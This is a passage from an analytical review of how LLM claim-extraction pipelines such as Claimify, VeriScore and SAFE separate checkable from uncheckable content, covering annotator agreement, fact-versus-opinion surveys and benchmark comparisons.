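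Claimify's trimmed version of the neutron star sentence keeps the word "can" in the claim that an explosion "can" spin the star to 600 rotations per second, while "could" counted against the sentence on transplantation. Both decisions are reasonable, since astronomers can measure rotation and nobody has defined what it takes to revolutionize transplantation. But the published reasoning relies heavily on "could", and replacing it with "will" would not have made the transplantation sentence any easier to check.

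The distinction between broad and specific statements is no clearer. In a sentence on Islamic calligraphy, Claimify removed the comment that its styles reflect the creativity of Islamic civilization but kept the statement that calligraphy "developed various styles and scripts over time and across regions", which the model labeled specific. That statement would fit almost any writing tradition that lasted for centuries, and it does not seem more specific than the sentence about archaeology. Keeping it affects the score because a claim this broad is almost certain to count as supported.

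Claimify's prompts are inconsistent about words such as "pivotal". The Selection prompt removes the word from the sentence about Project Green, as the annotators' guidelines do. However, an example in the Decomposition prompt accepts "John Smith's guidance has been pivotal in the growth of TurboCorp" as specific and verifiable, along with "TurboCorp is a successful startup". Selection runs first, so it should remove such words before Decomposition. If it misses one, the Decomposition prompt gives the model an example of keeping it.

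Selection also drops sentences that only introduce what follows or sum up what came before. This avoids counting the same information twice, but a summary can be wrong even when the details are right. Suppose an answer correctly gives the tax rates of five countries and then says that most of them are above 20%, when only two are. A model that applies the rule broadly will remove the summary, which contains the answer's only error.

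### Discarding ambiguous sentences

Sentences that pass Selection go to Disambiguation, where the model checks for words with an unclear reference and grammar that allows more than one reading. It then assesses whether a group of readers given the question and the context would probably agree on the meaning. If so, the model rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit; otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Claimify does not discard a sentence at this stage just because it is vague.

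Claimify discards a list item that mentions "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi" on 28 February 2018, because Taniguchi could have made the announcement or created the project. Both readings imply that a winning project was announced on that date, but Claimify doesn't check that part either. A search would have resolved the ambiguity, since Taniguchi designed the winning mascots for the Tokyo Olympics, but the prompt doesn't allow outside knowledge and the search for evidence comes later. Claimify also discards an item that credits Bohr, Schrödinger, Pauli and Pauling with developing quantum mechanics and electron shell theory, because it's unclear whether each of them worked on both.

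Claimify's caution is reasonable because an answer can lose points for a claim it doesn't contain if the extractor picks the wrong reading. VeriScore's prompt has no equivalent option. It requires every claim to make sense on its own, so the model has to guess or silently omit the claim. But Claimify's rule also means that unclear writing gets less scrutiny. If two answers contained the same mistake, only the one that stated it clearly would lose points.

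The rule also affects opinions next to facts. An example in the prompt reads "Sustainable manufacturing, as emphasized by John Smith and Jane Doe, is critical" for long-term success. Smith and Doe may have said it was critical, or they may have only emphasised the subject and the writer added the judgement. The correct response is to discard the sentence, although Smith and Doe emphasised sustainable manufacturing on either reading. Selection can remove an opinion and keep the fact beside it, but here the grammar doesn't show where the opinion begins.

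Decomposition then splits the remaining sentences into claims, with square brackets around words the model inferred from context. Decomposition found nothing to extract in 0.8% of cases. Claimify labels these sentences, and those that Selection drops, "No verifiable claims". It labels ambiguous sentences "Cannot be disambiguated". An evaluator could therefore report how much text was uncheckable and how much was unclear. Factual precision and F1@K use neither label.

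### Keeping predictions that have a source

Claimify's prompts include several statements about the future. The Selection stage leaves "Some economists anticipate the new regulation will immediately double production costs" unchanged because the sentence is about what economists expect. The Decomposition stage accepts a local council's expectation that its law will pass in January 2025. It also accepts an unattributed statement that companies which failed California's environmental standards will be required to spend 2% of their profits on carbon credits or similar measures, a requirement that a fact-checker could look up today. The future tense alone evidently does not exclude a sentence, though none of the examples is an unattributed forecast with a date and a number.

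In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to extract claims in four steps within a single call. Their prompt treats "X predicts Y" as a verifiable fact about what X said, "even if Y is speculative". It excludes speculation without a source, along with hypotheticals, normative opinions, instructions, introductions and summaries. Like Claimify, the pipeline discards a sentence if the context doesn't make its meaning clear.

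Under this rule, an answer that names its sources can lose points for misquoting them, while one that makes the same forecasts without attribution probably risks nothing. Vague attributions are even safer. A claim that "some economists" expect a given outcome will usually pass, because such economists are rarely hard to find.

The prompt does not define speculation. A forecast that the average heat pump price will be below £8,000 in December 2035 contains a number and a date, which are both on the list of things to include. But it has no source, so it may count as unattributed speculation, which is on the list of things to exclude.

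Statements about missing information are also on the excluded list. A biography of Lina Medina included the claims that she lived a "relatively private life", that she married in 1970, and that "little else is known" about her whereabouts. The trained model removed the last claim but kept "relatively private", which is harder to check. Excluding statements about missing information makes sense when a chatbot says that it found nothing, because that describes its search. But "little else is known" describes the public record, and would be false if a newspaper had recently interviewed her.

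The training method adds its own pressure to exclude. Magomere and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each and adjusts to earn more. Part of the reward comes from a second model that judges each extracted claim against five criteria. A claim that is not a single verifiable proposition scores zero, whatever its other qualities. The claims' scores then combine as a geometric mean:

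r = (s₁ × s₂ × ... × sₙ)^(1/n)

A single zero makes the product zero, so four excellent claims and one opinion score no higher on this part of the reward than five opinions. Removing the opinion restores the full amount. None of the five criteria measures whether the claims cover everything checkable in the sentence, so omitting a doubtful claim does not lower this part of the reward.

Two other parts of the reward limit omissions. One gives a little credit for returning at least one claim. The other compares the verifier's verdict with a known label for the whole sentence, so a model that leaves out the only false part may lose reward because the sentence is then judged supported. Leaving out a true part doesn't carry this risk, so excluding doubtful content is usually safer.

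The reward also brings back SAFE's relevance test. Under the prompt, relevance does not affect whether to include a claim, but the judge's largest weight, 0.40, is on whether the claim would help someone find relevant evidence. Background unrelated to the question fails this criterion, so training on the reward encourages a model to omit accurate asides that the prompt instructs it to keep.

### Filters on benchmarks and research reports

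Researchers also filter the statements they use to test verifiers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and used a language model to label each one verifiable, ambiguous or unverifiable. Only the verifiable ones were kept, which removed about 42% of the examples. Not all of the removed statements were opinions. The model saw each statement without its context, and it rejected "This is not considered overpopulation" because "This" was unclear. The previous sentence might have explained it, which is why VeriScore and Claimify supply surrounding sentences.

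Of the 1,749 examples that passed the filter, Seo and colleagues classed 159 as ambiguous after further checks. In the largest group, the evidence document had gaps or indirect references, such as omitting the full name of the person in the statement. A filter applied only to the statement cannot detect this. The researchers also removed the ambiguous examples before ranking the verifiers, so their accuracy figures describe performance on clearer material than an extractor is likely to supply.

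Research reports are harder to filter because their conclusions are often conjectures. Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026) describe *Nomad*, a system that explores a collection of documents and writes reports on connections nobody asked about. One agent investigates a hypothesis and proposes a finding, and another checks the finding against the same sources and scores it. If the score is too low, the first agent receives comments and tries again. Only findings that pass go into a report. This step filters findings by whether the sources support them rather than by whether they can be checked, and it happens before the report is written.

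Nomad used documents by the World Health Organization and other UN bodies to generate the hypothesis that COVID-19 had started a vicious circle in poorer countries. Under this hypothesis, economic hardship worsened diabetes, the resulting infections increased antibiotic use, and growing resistance to antibiotics raised the cost of treatment. The hypothesis ends with the claim that breaking the circle "requires integrated policies". An extractor that followed the rules of Magomere and colleagues would probably drop that claim as a normative opinion. It might keep the causal links as specific claims, or drop them as unattributed speculation. If it dropped them, the factuality score would cover a report's figures and quotations but not the argument that connects them.

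### Where the rules conflict

The table compares the five pipelines that extract claims from answers. "Keep by default" means SAFE extracts the content unless its relevance check removes it. "No rule" means the published instructions do not specify whether to keep or discard the content, so the outcome depends on the model.

| Content | SAFE | Factcheck-GPT | VeriScore | Claimify | Distill and Align | Comparison |
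|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion with no factual content | Keep by default | Discard | Discard | Discard | Discard | Conflict |
| Advice or instruction | Keep by default | Discard imperatives | Discard | Discard | Discard | Conflict |
| Unattributed speculation | Keep by default | No rule | Discard hypotheticals | Discard | Discard | Conflict; one silent |
| Dated, specific forecast without a source | Keep by default | No rule | No rule | No rule | Unclear | Mostly silent |
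| Forecast with a source | Keep by default | No rule | Keep direct quotations | Keep | Keep | No conflict; one silent |
| Vague praise within a factual sentence | Keep by default | No rule | No rule | Trim, though one example keeps "pivotal" | Trim | Conflict; two silent |
| Sentence that context cannot clarify | Rewrite | Rewrite | No rule | Discard all of it | Discard all of it | Conflict; one silent |
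| Personal experience | Keep by default | Discard | Discard | No rule | No rule | Conflict; two silent |
| Obvious common knowledge | Keep by default | Discard | No rule | No rule | No rule | Conflict; three silent |
| Introduction or summary | Keep by default | No rule | No rule | Discard | Discard | Conflict; two silent |
| Fact unrelated to the question | Discard | No rule | No rule | Keep | Keep, but training discourages it | Conflict; two silent |

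## How far people agree on which sentences are checkable

Pipelines differ partly because their designers chose different rules, but people who apply the same rule to the same sentence also disagree fairly often. A plain percentage of matching labels can hide this. If 90% of sentences contain a claim, two people who label at random in that proportion will still agree on 82% of them. Researchers therefore report chance-corrected agreement, usually as Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than random labelling would produce. Both measures have the form

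agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so anyone who knows the mix of labels can work back to the share of sentences in dispute.

### Chatbot answers

The study closest to factuality scoring is Metropolitansky and Larson's test of Claimify. They split 396 answers from Bing Chat, Microsoft's search-based chatbot, into 6,490 sentences. One of them and two colleagues who had not worked on Claimify marked whether each sentence contained a factual claim and whether they were confident in that judgment.

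The three annotators labelled nine answers and discussed their disagreements, then did the same with nine more. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.54 in the second. They then divided up the other 378 answers, with two people independently labelling each, and alpha reached 0.72. Each practice round covered only about 150 sentences, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

About 63% of the sentences contained a claim, so an alpha of 0.72 means the annotators gave different labels to roughly 13% of all the sentences. Alpha was 0.86 on the 82% of sentences where both annotators were confident. If the mix of labels was similar throughout, they disagreed on about four in ten of the remaining sentences, which is little better than guessing. However, an untagged sentence counted as a confident "no", so the confidence tags don't distinguish sentences an annotator overlooked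 from those they firmly rejected.

The author settled every disagreement in the 378 answers, about 800 sentences by the estimate above. If the author had been one of the two annotators, the author's label stood. In the remaining answers, the author reviewed the dispute and decided. The labels for these sentences therefore record the judgement of one person, who also co-wrote the paper that uses the labels to compare Claimify with competing methods.

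Annotators could also agree that a sentence contained a claim but disagree about which parts were checkable. They only had to decide whether it contained at least one claim, and the guidelines' standard for a claim was low. In one example, the writer argues that industry events can help new ventures, "as demonstrated by Jane's experience" at a networking club. The sentence counts as containing a claim because Jane had an experience there, so two annotators could both accept it and still disagree about whether its main point is checkable.

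### Political speeches and tweets

For AFaCTA, Ni and colleagues had two doctoral students label 816 sentences from governors' 2022 speeches and 140 tweets about COVID-19. Both students knew the subject matter and the research on claim detection. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 on the speeches and 0.58 on the tweets.

Kappa was lower for the tweets largely because 81% of them contained a claim, compared with 64% of the speech sentences, so more agreement would be expected by chance. The lower figure does not mean that the tweets were harder to label. Before the two experts debated their disagreements, their labels matched the final ones 92.8% of the time on average for speeches and 92.9% for tweets. Only one expert can match the final label on a disputed sentence, so if the debate did not change the labels they already agreed on, they had disagreed on about 14% of the sentences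 in each set.

Most of the disagreements concerned sentences that were specific in one respect and vague in another. When a governor said that recent years had been "especially trying for our medical professionals", the experts agreed to label the sentence verifiable because data on workload and stress could confirm it. They labelled a remark that "evil acts against innocent people" had made residents feel less safe unverifiable, because people define evil acts differently. But surveys can measure fear of crime as well as stress among nurses, and another pair of experts might have reversed either decision. Other disputes had a clear answer. A promise to "fully fund our rainy-day accounts" seemed at first to be a vague metaphor, but American states commonly use the phrase for their budget reserves, which anyone can look up.

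Agreement can be lower still when annotators must also judge importance. Majer and Šnajder list published agreement figures of 0.47 for a dataset of check-worthy environmental claims and 0.405 for one of claims in COVID-19 news. The datasets use different measures of agreement, so these figures can be compared only roughly with Ni and colleagues' 0.69.

Ni and colleagues (2024) also tested whether GPT-4 could do some of the experts' work. The model labelled each sentence in three ways: by answering yes or no directly, by extracting the factual part and reasoning about whether anyone could verify it, and by generating arguments for both sides and judging them twice, in a different order each time. All the reasoning paths agreed on 49% of the speech sentences. On those, GPT-4 matched the final label 98.5% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the experts' first attempts. On the other sentences,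 agreement with the final label fell to 74.6% for GPT-4 but only to 90.8% for the experts.

GPT-4 made six errors on the sentences where its reasoning paths agreed, and at least one is debatable. It counted "I'm glad to be back at the capitol" as containing a fact, while the experts did not. But the experts' guidelines accept the facts in a governor's thanks to his wife, and the experts also accepted a passing mention that it was an election year, which GPT-4 missed.

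In 2025, Metropolitansky and Larson ran AFaCTA with a newer model, GPT-4o, on the Bing Chat answers. It matched their human labels on 81.6% of sentences, whereas GPT-4 had matched 86.3% of Ni and colleagues' labels overall. The lower figure does not show that GPT-4o was worse, because the texts were different and the 2025 labels followed stricter rules on predictions and introductory sentences. Both models are several generations behind those of late 2026, so neither figure is a good estimate of a current model's score.

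### Subjectivity in news articles

Antici, Galassi and colleagues (2023) measured how far people agree on which sentences are subjective. For *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles*, seven annotators with backgrounds in linguistics or computing labelled sentences about controversial political topics. Agreement (alpha) was 0.40 in a first pilot of 270 sentences. After the team revised the guidelines, two annotators independently labelled each of 1,049 sentences, and alpha was 0.51. Each pair then discussed its ambiguous sentences, which raised alpha to 0.83, and a third annotator decided the 89 sentences still in dispute.

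The mix of labels implies that the pairs first disagreed on about 23% of sentences, and discussion cut this to 8.5%. The agreement score of 0.83 is not comparable with Claimify's 0.72, because it was measured after the annotators had tried to persuade each other. The score of 0.51 is probably a better guide to how far new annotators would agree if they received only the written guidelines.

A second pilot tested whether surrounding text helps annotators agree. Those who saw the whole article reached an alpha of 0.38, against 0.53 for those who saw each sentence alone. In discussion, the team concluded that people may have been quicker to call an ambiguous sentence subjective when the sentences around it clearly were. The pilot is weak evidence because it had only 70 sentences and different people in each group, but it is a reason to test the usual assumption that context helps. Claimify's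 guidelines, for example, describe considering the sentences before and after as "extremely important".

The organisers of CheckThat!, an annual set of competitions in automated fact-checking, adopted these guidelines for a task on detecting subjectivity. By 2025 the task covered news in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, German and Italian, according to *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams. The 2026 edition has no subjectivity task. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes its three tasks: finding the scientific papers behind social media posts, checking claims about numbers and dates, and writing full fact-checking articles.

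A subjectivity detector would make a poor filter for a factuality score, because objective does not mean checkable under these guidelines. Reports of other people's opinions count as objective, which suits fact-checking. A writer's statements about their own feelings also count as objective, because nobody knows those feelings better than the writer, even though no search could confirm them. Sarcastic sentences count as subjective even if they contain a false statistic.

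### Surveys of the public

The annotators in these studies were specialists. In early 2018, Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* tested 5,035 American adults on a similar task, asking them to sort five factual statements and five opinions. The instructions defined a factual statement as one that objective evidence could prove or disprove, whether or not it was accurate. Most people classified at least three of the five correctly in each set, which Pew called only a little better than guessing. That description is slightly harsh, because 17% of people with low political awareness identified all five factual statements, compared with the 3% expected from guessing.

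Political loyalties affected the answers. The statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States is factual, but only 63% of Republicans classified it that way, compared with 89% of Democrats. The claim that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy" was one of the opinions, but 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans called it factual.

*Fact-opinion differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024) reports a 2019 survey of about 2,500 Americans that repeated Pew's ten statements and added two. The average respondent got 64.6% of the original ten right, down from 69.3% in Pew's survey, and 45.7% of respondents did no better than chance on all twelve. After adjusting for guessing, Mettler and Mondak attributed 26.9% of performance to accuracy, 28.5% to partisan error and 44.6% to other error. People with more education, political knowledge or cognitive ability made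 fewer nonpartisan errors but about as many partisan ones.

Respondents did worst on the statement that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old. This is a false factual claim, but only 26% classified it as a statement of fact. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many respondents thought people who believe it are wrong but entitled to their opinion. An annotator who reasoned this way when labelling chatbot answers would tend to exclude false claims in particular, which would raise the answers' scores.

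Some of the partisan gap may come from insincere answers. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (2025), Graham and Yair ran four experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. Political opponents classified statements as fact or opinion more similarly when they could first say whether they agreed with a statement or thought it accurate. Graham and Yair estimate that answers given to express a political view had inflated the gap by about 50–60% in the United States and 30% in Israel. Accuracy did not improve, because while some people had knowingly chosen the wrong answer to make a point, others had chosen the right one only because it suited their side.

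Pew also included two statements it considered borderline, and most respondents called each one an opinion. One was a prediction that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans "would not reduce terrorism in the U.S." The other was that voter fraud "has undermined the results of our elections", whose truth depends on how much fraud it takes to undermine a result. Treating that second statement as opinion leaves its assertion of substantial fraud unchecked. Pew's answer key is also open to question. The statement that ISIS lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017 is classified as factual in the key. Mettler and Mondak used the same key, but they now consider the statement borderline because "significant" is subjective.

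People sometimes ask fact-checking tools about statements that cannot be checked. In *What do people want to fact-check?* (2026), 457 people submitted nearly 2,500 statements to an interactive system. The researchers judged that about a quarter could not be settled by any evidence, including moral judgements and speculative predictions. Some users may have thought these statements were checkable, while others may have known they were not and wanted an answer anyway.

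### What training and written guidelines can fix

Short training can help people tell checkable statements from uncheckable ones. In a randomised experiment reported in *Is That Even Checkable?* (Merpert, Furman and colleagues, 2018), 3,357 people sorted eight statements from a fictional political speech into these two categories. They were right 69% of the time on average, and those who had taken the training did significantly better.

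Training and guidelines help most when annotators lack a convention. For example, the idea of checkability does not determine whether "Climate change has had several significant economic effects, such as:" should count as a claim when a list of those effects follows. Under Claimify's guidelines, such introductions usually do not count, and a chatbot's statement that its search found nothing never does. Once annotators know these rules, they have little reason to disagree about such sentences. Discussion also helps annotators correct slips and fill gaps in their knowledge, as with the rainy-day accounts.

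People can agree on labels because they follow the same rule, even if the rule is wrong. If two teams adopted opposite rules about predictions, the members of each team could agree almost perfectly with one another while the two teams disagreed about every prediction. The figures of 0.69 and 0.72 measure agreement among people who shared a set of guidelines, so they do not show how well the labels would match another team's.

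Disagreement about vague sentences is harder to fix, because annotators still have to decide how much detail is enough, and examples help only with similar sentences. Partisan bias may be similarly hard to reduce, since Mettler and Mondak found it about as common among well-informed people as among less informed people. None of the annotation studies tested whether annotators' politics affected their labels.

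Written guidelines also leave out much of what annotators learn by discussing cases. Majer and Šnajder tested GPT-4-turbo with and without the guidelines that Ni and colleagues' experts had used. The model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84 when the prompt asked only whether a sentence contained a factual claim. It scored 0.54 when the prompt included the guidelines' definitions and principles, and 0.56 when the prompt also included their examples. Labelling every sentence as a claim would have scored 0.78.

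The guidelines seem to have made the model too strict. Majer and Šnajder found 65 sentences that all three of their models mislabelled however detailed the guidelines were. The experts had accepted all 65 as claims. One was "Too many people are struggling to make ends meet." The experts were presumably thinking of household finances, which statistics can describe, but a reader could just as reasonably focus on "too many" and call it an opinion. Missing context was part of the problem, because the experts had seen neighbouring sentences that the models had not. Adding those sentences and details of the speaker to the fullest prompt raised GPT-4-turbo's score to 0.73, still below its score with the one-line question.

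### Why disagreement limits measured accuracy

Researchers measure an extractor's accuracy by comparing its decisions with human labels, so disagreement among the people affects the result. Suppose two annotators disagree on a share d of the sentences. Whatever the final label for a disputed sentence, only one of them can match it. Their average accuracy therefore cannot exceed

1 − d/2

The table applies this to the independent labels in each study. The disputed shares are estimates from the published agreement or accuracy figures.

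| Text | Study | Chance-corrected agreement | Share disputed | Highest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat answers | Metropolitansky and Larson | 0.72 | about 13% | about 93% |
| Governors' speeches | Ni and colleagues | 0.69 | about 14% | about 93% |
| COVID-19 tweets | Ni and colleagues | 0.58 | about 14% | about 93% |
| News articles (subjectivity) | Antici and colleagues | 0.51 | about 23% | about 88% |

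The same limit applies to an extractor that handles every undisputed sentence correctly but has an even chance of matching the final label on the disputed ones. Claimify's accuracy of 91.8% against the Bing Chat labels is close to that limit.

An extractor can exceed the limit, as GPT-4 did on the sentences where its reasoning paths agreed. Some disputes come from slips, and a careful model can get those right. On the rest, an extractor can gain only by predicting how the person who settled the dispute would decide. This is easier if that person or a close colleague also wrote the extractor's prompt. A score of 97% on the Bing Chat answers could therefore reflect either better detection of checkable content or a closer match to one author's judgement.

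The choice of annotator can also change an extractor's score. If two people disagree on 13% of sentences, the extractor's accuracy could differ by up to 13 percentage points depending on whose labels are used. The difference will usually be smaller because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out, but a gap of one or two points between extractors could easily depend on who settled the disputes. Reporting accuracy separately for agreed and disputed sentences would show how much the disputed ones affect the scores. Ni and colleagues published each expert's labels, and Antici and colleagues flagged the 89 sentences that needed a third annotator, so others can make this comparison with their data.

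## How accurately extractors separate checkable from uncheckable content

An extractor can err by keeping an opinion or dropping a fact. Two published tests compare extractors directly, and their results appear to conflict. In one, people overwhelmingly preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's. In the other, VeriScore missed more than four in ten checkable details, while SAFE missed about one in eight.

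### The preference study

Song and colleagues took 15 texts from each of eight collections: Wikipedia, general web pages, chatbot biographies, shared ChatGPT conversations, two Reddit question forums, short stories, and Reddit posts asking whether the poster behaved badly in a personal dispute. They cut each text to at most 300 words. GPT-4 extracted claims from half the texts and Claude 3 from the other half. Each model used both VeriScore's prompt and SAFE's. Three hired annotators saw every text beside its two lists of claims, in random order, and chose the better list.

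The three annotators chose SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 cases, and called the choice difficult in 19 of those. They clearly preferred VeriScore's list in all eight collections, including biographies, the genre for which SAFE's splitting prompt was originally written. All three agreed on 99 of the 120 texts, so the result does not depend on one person's taste.

The annotators partly cited opinions and personal stories as reasons, but they also complained of repetition. From one text on Longwood House, SAFE extracted separate claims that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. The last two are nearly the same opinion, and a scorer would count it twice. Other claims, such as "All My Sons has key themes," were too vague to be useful. An annotator could therefore have preferred VeriScore's list because it was tidier, regardless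 of what it left out.

It is also unclear how much weight the annotators gave to omissions. Song and colleagues report that they asked for the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, but the on-screen question asked only which list "better covers the verifiable content in the source text". Neither version specifies how to weigh missing facts against wrongly included opinions.

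The choice of texts favoured an extractor that could return no claims. In the paper's sample task, a school pupil describes a geometry test. One list has seven claims, including "I've never been great at math", and the other contains only the words "No verifiable claims." Under VeriScore's rules the second list is correct, because the pupil is describing personal experiences. Stories and personal disputes made up a quarter of the texts, and SAFE was almost certain to lose on them because it has no instruction for text without factual claims.

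As further evidence that their extractor keeps only verifiable claims, Song and colleagues report that it found 0.03 claims per sentence in GPT-4's short stories and 2.31 in its continuations of non-fiction books. The difference suggests that the extractor responds to the kind of text it is given, but it doesn't show how many facts the extractor misses. An extractor that missed half the facts in every genre would produce the same contrast, so a test of omissions needs an independent record of what each text contains.

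### Scoring sentences and elements

Metropolitansky and Larson built such a record for the Bing Chat answers described in the previous section. They compared six methods, all running on GPT-4o, and scored them at two levels. At the sentence level, they used the human labels and counted an extractor as right if it took at least one claim from a sentence that contains one, or nothing from a sentence that does not.

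Sentence-level scoring gives credit for very poor extractions. In the paper's example, one method extracts two claims from the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes": that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes. Another method extracts the claims that the flag has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. Both methods get the same score because both identified the sentence as containing a fact. But the first method kept the opinion and lost both numbers, so an answer that gave the flag 48 stars would pass its check.

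Element-level scoring is meant to detect this. GPT-4o breaks each sentence into its distinct pieces of information and labels each one verifiable or unverifiable. With a second prompt, it then decides whether the extracted claims cover each element, either explicitly or by implication. The two measures are

element-level recall = verifiable elements covered / all verifiable elements

specificity = unverifiable elements not explicitly stated / all unverifiable elements

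Both formulas treat implied content leniently. A verifiable element counts as covered even if the claims only imply it, and an unverifiable element counts against the extractor only if a claim states it outright. For the flag sentence, the claims about 50 stars and 13 stripes would get the full score on both measures, and the claims about an iconic flag with numerous stars would get zero on both.

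The table gives the results. AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT have no element scores because Metropolitansky and Larson used them only to classify whole sentences.

| Method | Sentence recall | Sentence specificity | Element recall | Element specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
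| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| AFaCTA | 94.5% | 59.8% | – | – |
| Factcheck-GPT | 96.1% | 56.5% | – | – |

SAFE and DnD find nearly every sentence that contains a fact because they extract something from nearly every sentence. SAFE correctly skips only 6.5% of sentences without a factual claim. VeriScore skips 97.9% of them, but it covers only 56.1% of the verifiable elements. Claimify covers about as many verifiable elements as SAFE and leaves out 88.8% of the unverifiable ones.

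The published precision figures imply that about 79% of the elements were verifiable. At that rate, from a text with 100 elements, SAFE would keep 69 verifiable elements and about 15 unverifiable ones. Claimify would keep 69 verifiable and 2 unverifiable elements, and VeriScore would keep 44 verifiable and at most 1 unverifiable.

Extractors also leave out verifiable content that they are supposed to keep. About 63% of the elements that VeriScore left out were verifiable, compared with 34% for Claimify, the best method in this test. Even with Claimify, a reader cannot assume that excluded content was uncheckable.

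### Why the two tests seem to clash

The benchmark's sentence-level results agree with the annotators' judgments. VeriScore made the right decision on 79% of sentences and SAFE on 65%. The order reverses only at the element level, where VeriScore was correct on 64.7% of elements and SAFE on 74.6%.

One reason is that about 79% of the elements were verifiable, while only 63% of the sentences contained a claim, so a cautious extractor is penalized more for each omission when elements are the unit. If verifiable and unverifiable elements carry equal weight as groups, VeriScore is ahead again, averaging 76.5% across recall and specificity, compared with 56.8% for SAFE. Which extractor is better therefore depends on whether missing a fact or keeping an opinion does more harm, and the annotators seem to have minded the opinions more.

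A side-by-side choice also records only which list won, not by how much. An extractor that is slightly better on every text can win every comparison and still miss half the facts. Annotators can't penalise what both lists leave out, because they are comparing the lists with each other. If only VeriScore missed a fact, it would often have appeared in SAFE's list, but an annotator would have had to pick it out from repetitions, opinions and trivia.

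The benchmark's texts are all fact-filled answers from a search-based chatbot, while the preference study included fiction and personal anecdotes. An extractor that tends to return too few claims will therefore look better in the preference study than on the benchmark.

The two results are compatible. SAFE sends the verifier a lot of material that no search can settle, and VeriScore avoids this partly by leaving out much that could be checked. A 93% win rate is therefore poor evidence that VeriScore's claims represent the whole answer.

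### Limits of the benchmark

Most of the limitations concern whether the exact percentages would hold for other models and kinds of text. Metropolitansky and Larson tested one model on one collection of answers. Bing Chat wrote those answers from search results, so they give no direct evidence about speeches, medical advice or fiction. VeriScore developed its prompt with GPT-4 and Claude 3, and another model might follow the same list of exclusions less strictly.

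The methods also ran under unequal conditions. Claimify ran each of its first two stages three times per sentence and passed the sentence on only if at least two runs were favourable, whereas VeriScore used a single call. Claimify's first stage also received five sentences of context on each side of the target sentence. VeriScore received three before and one after, and Factcheck-GPT's classifier received none, although the human annotators had read the whole answer. Some of Claimify's lead may come from the extra calls and context. This does not matter to someone choosing a finished tool, but it weakens the comparison as a test of the prompts' rules.

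Claimify and the benchmark also come from the same authors, and the extraction prompt even shares an example, the sentence about Project Green, with the annotators' guidelines. This overlap gives Claimify an advantage that has little to do with how well it extracts claims. AFaCTA, by contrast, can score lower because its own rule on predictions is looser. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), which tests the extraction of company promises, lists "inconsistent claim criteria" as a type of error, where a model follows its instructions but the human annotators used a different standard. Part of VeriScore's low recall may have the same cause, since its prompt emphasizes named entities and numbers and the guidelines do not.

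Researchers in this field normally test their own methods, as Song and colleagues also did, which is a reason to discount small differences. Claimify's 31-point lead over VeriScore in element recall is too large to dismiss for that reason, but its 0.2-point lead over SAFE is not meaningful.

The element scores have a further weakness because GPT-4o both wrote the claims and graded them. If it misclassifies some kind of statement as unverifiable, it may omit the statement during extraction and then fail to count the omission as an error. Metropolitansky and Larson checked the grading by hand on 80 random sentences. The elements were complete, accurate and correctly labelled in 76 of them. For those 76 sentences, they disagreed with 25 of 806 coverage decisions, and in 24 of the 25 the model had marked an element as covered when it was not. True recall is therefore probably a little lower for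 every method than the table shows.

A larger problem is that GPT-4o, the grader, agreed with the human labels less often than Claimify, the system it was grading. If a sentence counts as factual whenever it has at least one verifiable element, GPT-4o's element labels matched the human labels on only 81% of sentences, while Claimify's own decisions matched them on 91.8%. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore calculated element scores only for the sentences where GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones.

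That filter removed about 1,100 sentences, probably including a disproportionate share of borderline ones, since a model and a person are most likely to disagree where checkability is doubtful. The element scores therefore describe performance on the easier cases. If Claimify covered only half the verifiable elements in the removed sentences, and those sentences averaged as many such elements as the rest, its overall recall would be about 80% instead of 87.6%. The sentence scores avoid this problem because they use the human labels throughout.

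Both levels leave out the sentences that Claimify discarded as ambiguous. Its final stage never processed them, so what it would have extracted is unknown, but a user of Claimify still loses whatever facts they contain. The excluded sentences made up 9% of the total, and about 8% were unusable for other reasons. Counting the remaining 1% or so as misses would lower Claimify's sentence recall by only roughly two points.

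### What extractors wrongly keep

Polite filler is a common source of unwanted claims. One answer praised the user's question about sustainable architecture, and an extractor turned the compliment into claims that the question is interesting and that it is important. A different set of claims, about gene therapy, included "Gene therapy is promising."

Even VeriScore extracts some unverifiable claims from fiction. Song and colleagues examined the few claims it extracted from short stories by two models. About 17% of those from Gemma-2B's stories and 29% of those from GPT-4o's could not be verified. This hardly matters for fiction, which nobody should score for factuality, but it shows that high specificity on chatbot answers does not extend to every kind of text.

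Extractors can also produce claims that are not in the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o to judge whether each claim followed from its source sentence and context. About 99% of Claimify's and VeriScore's claims did, compared with 96.6% of SAFE's and 89.1% of DnD's. One answer contained a list of medical technologies and a statement that digital health tools could make care more affordable. The extracted claim wrongly attributed this benefit to single cell analysis, brain mapping, smart pills and five other technologies. DnD has the highest element recall in the table, but about one in nine of its claims was judged not to follow from the source, so a factuality score based on DnD's claims would partly measure the extractor's errors.

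### What extractors wrongly drop

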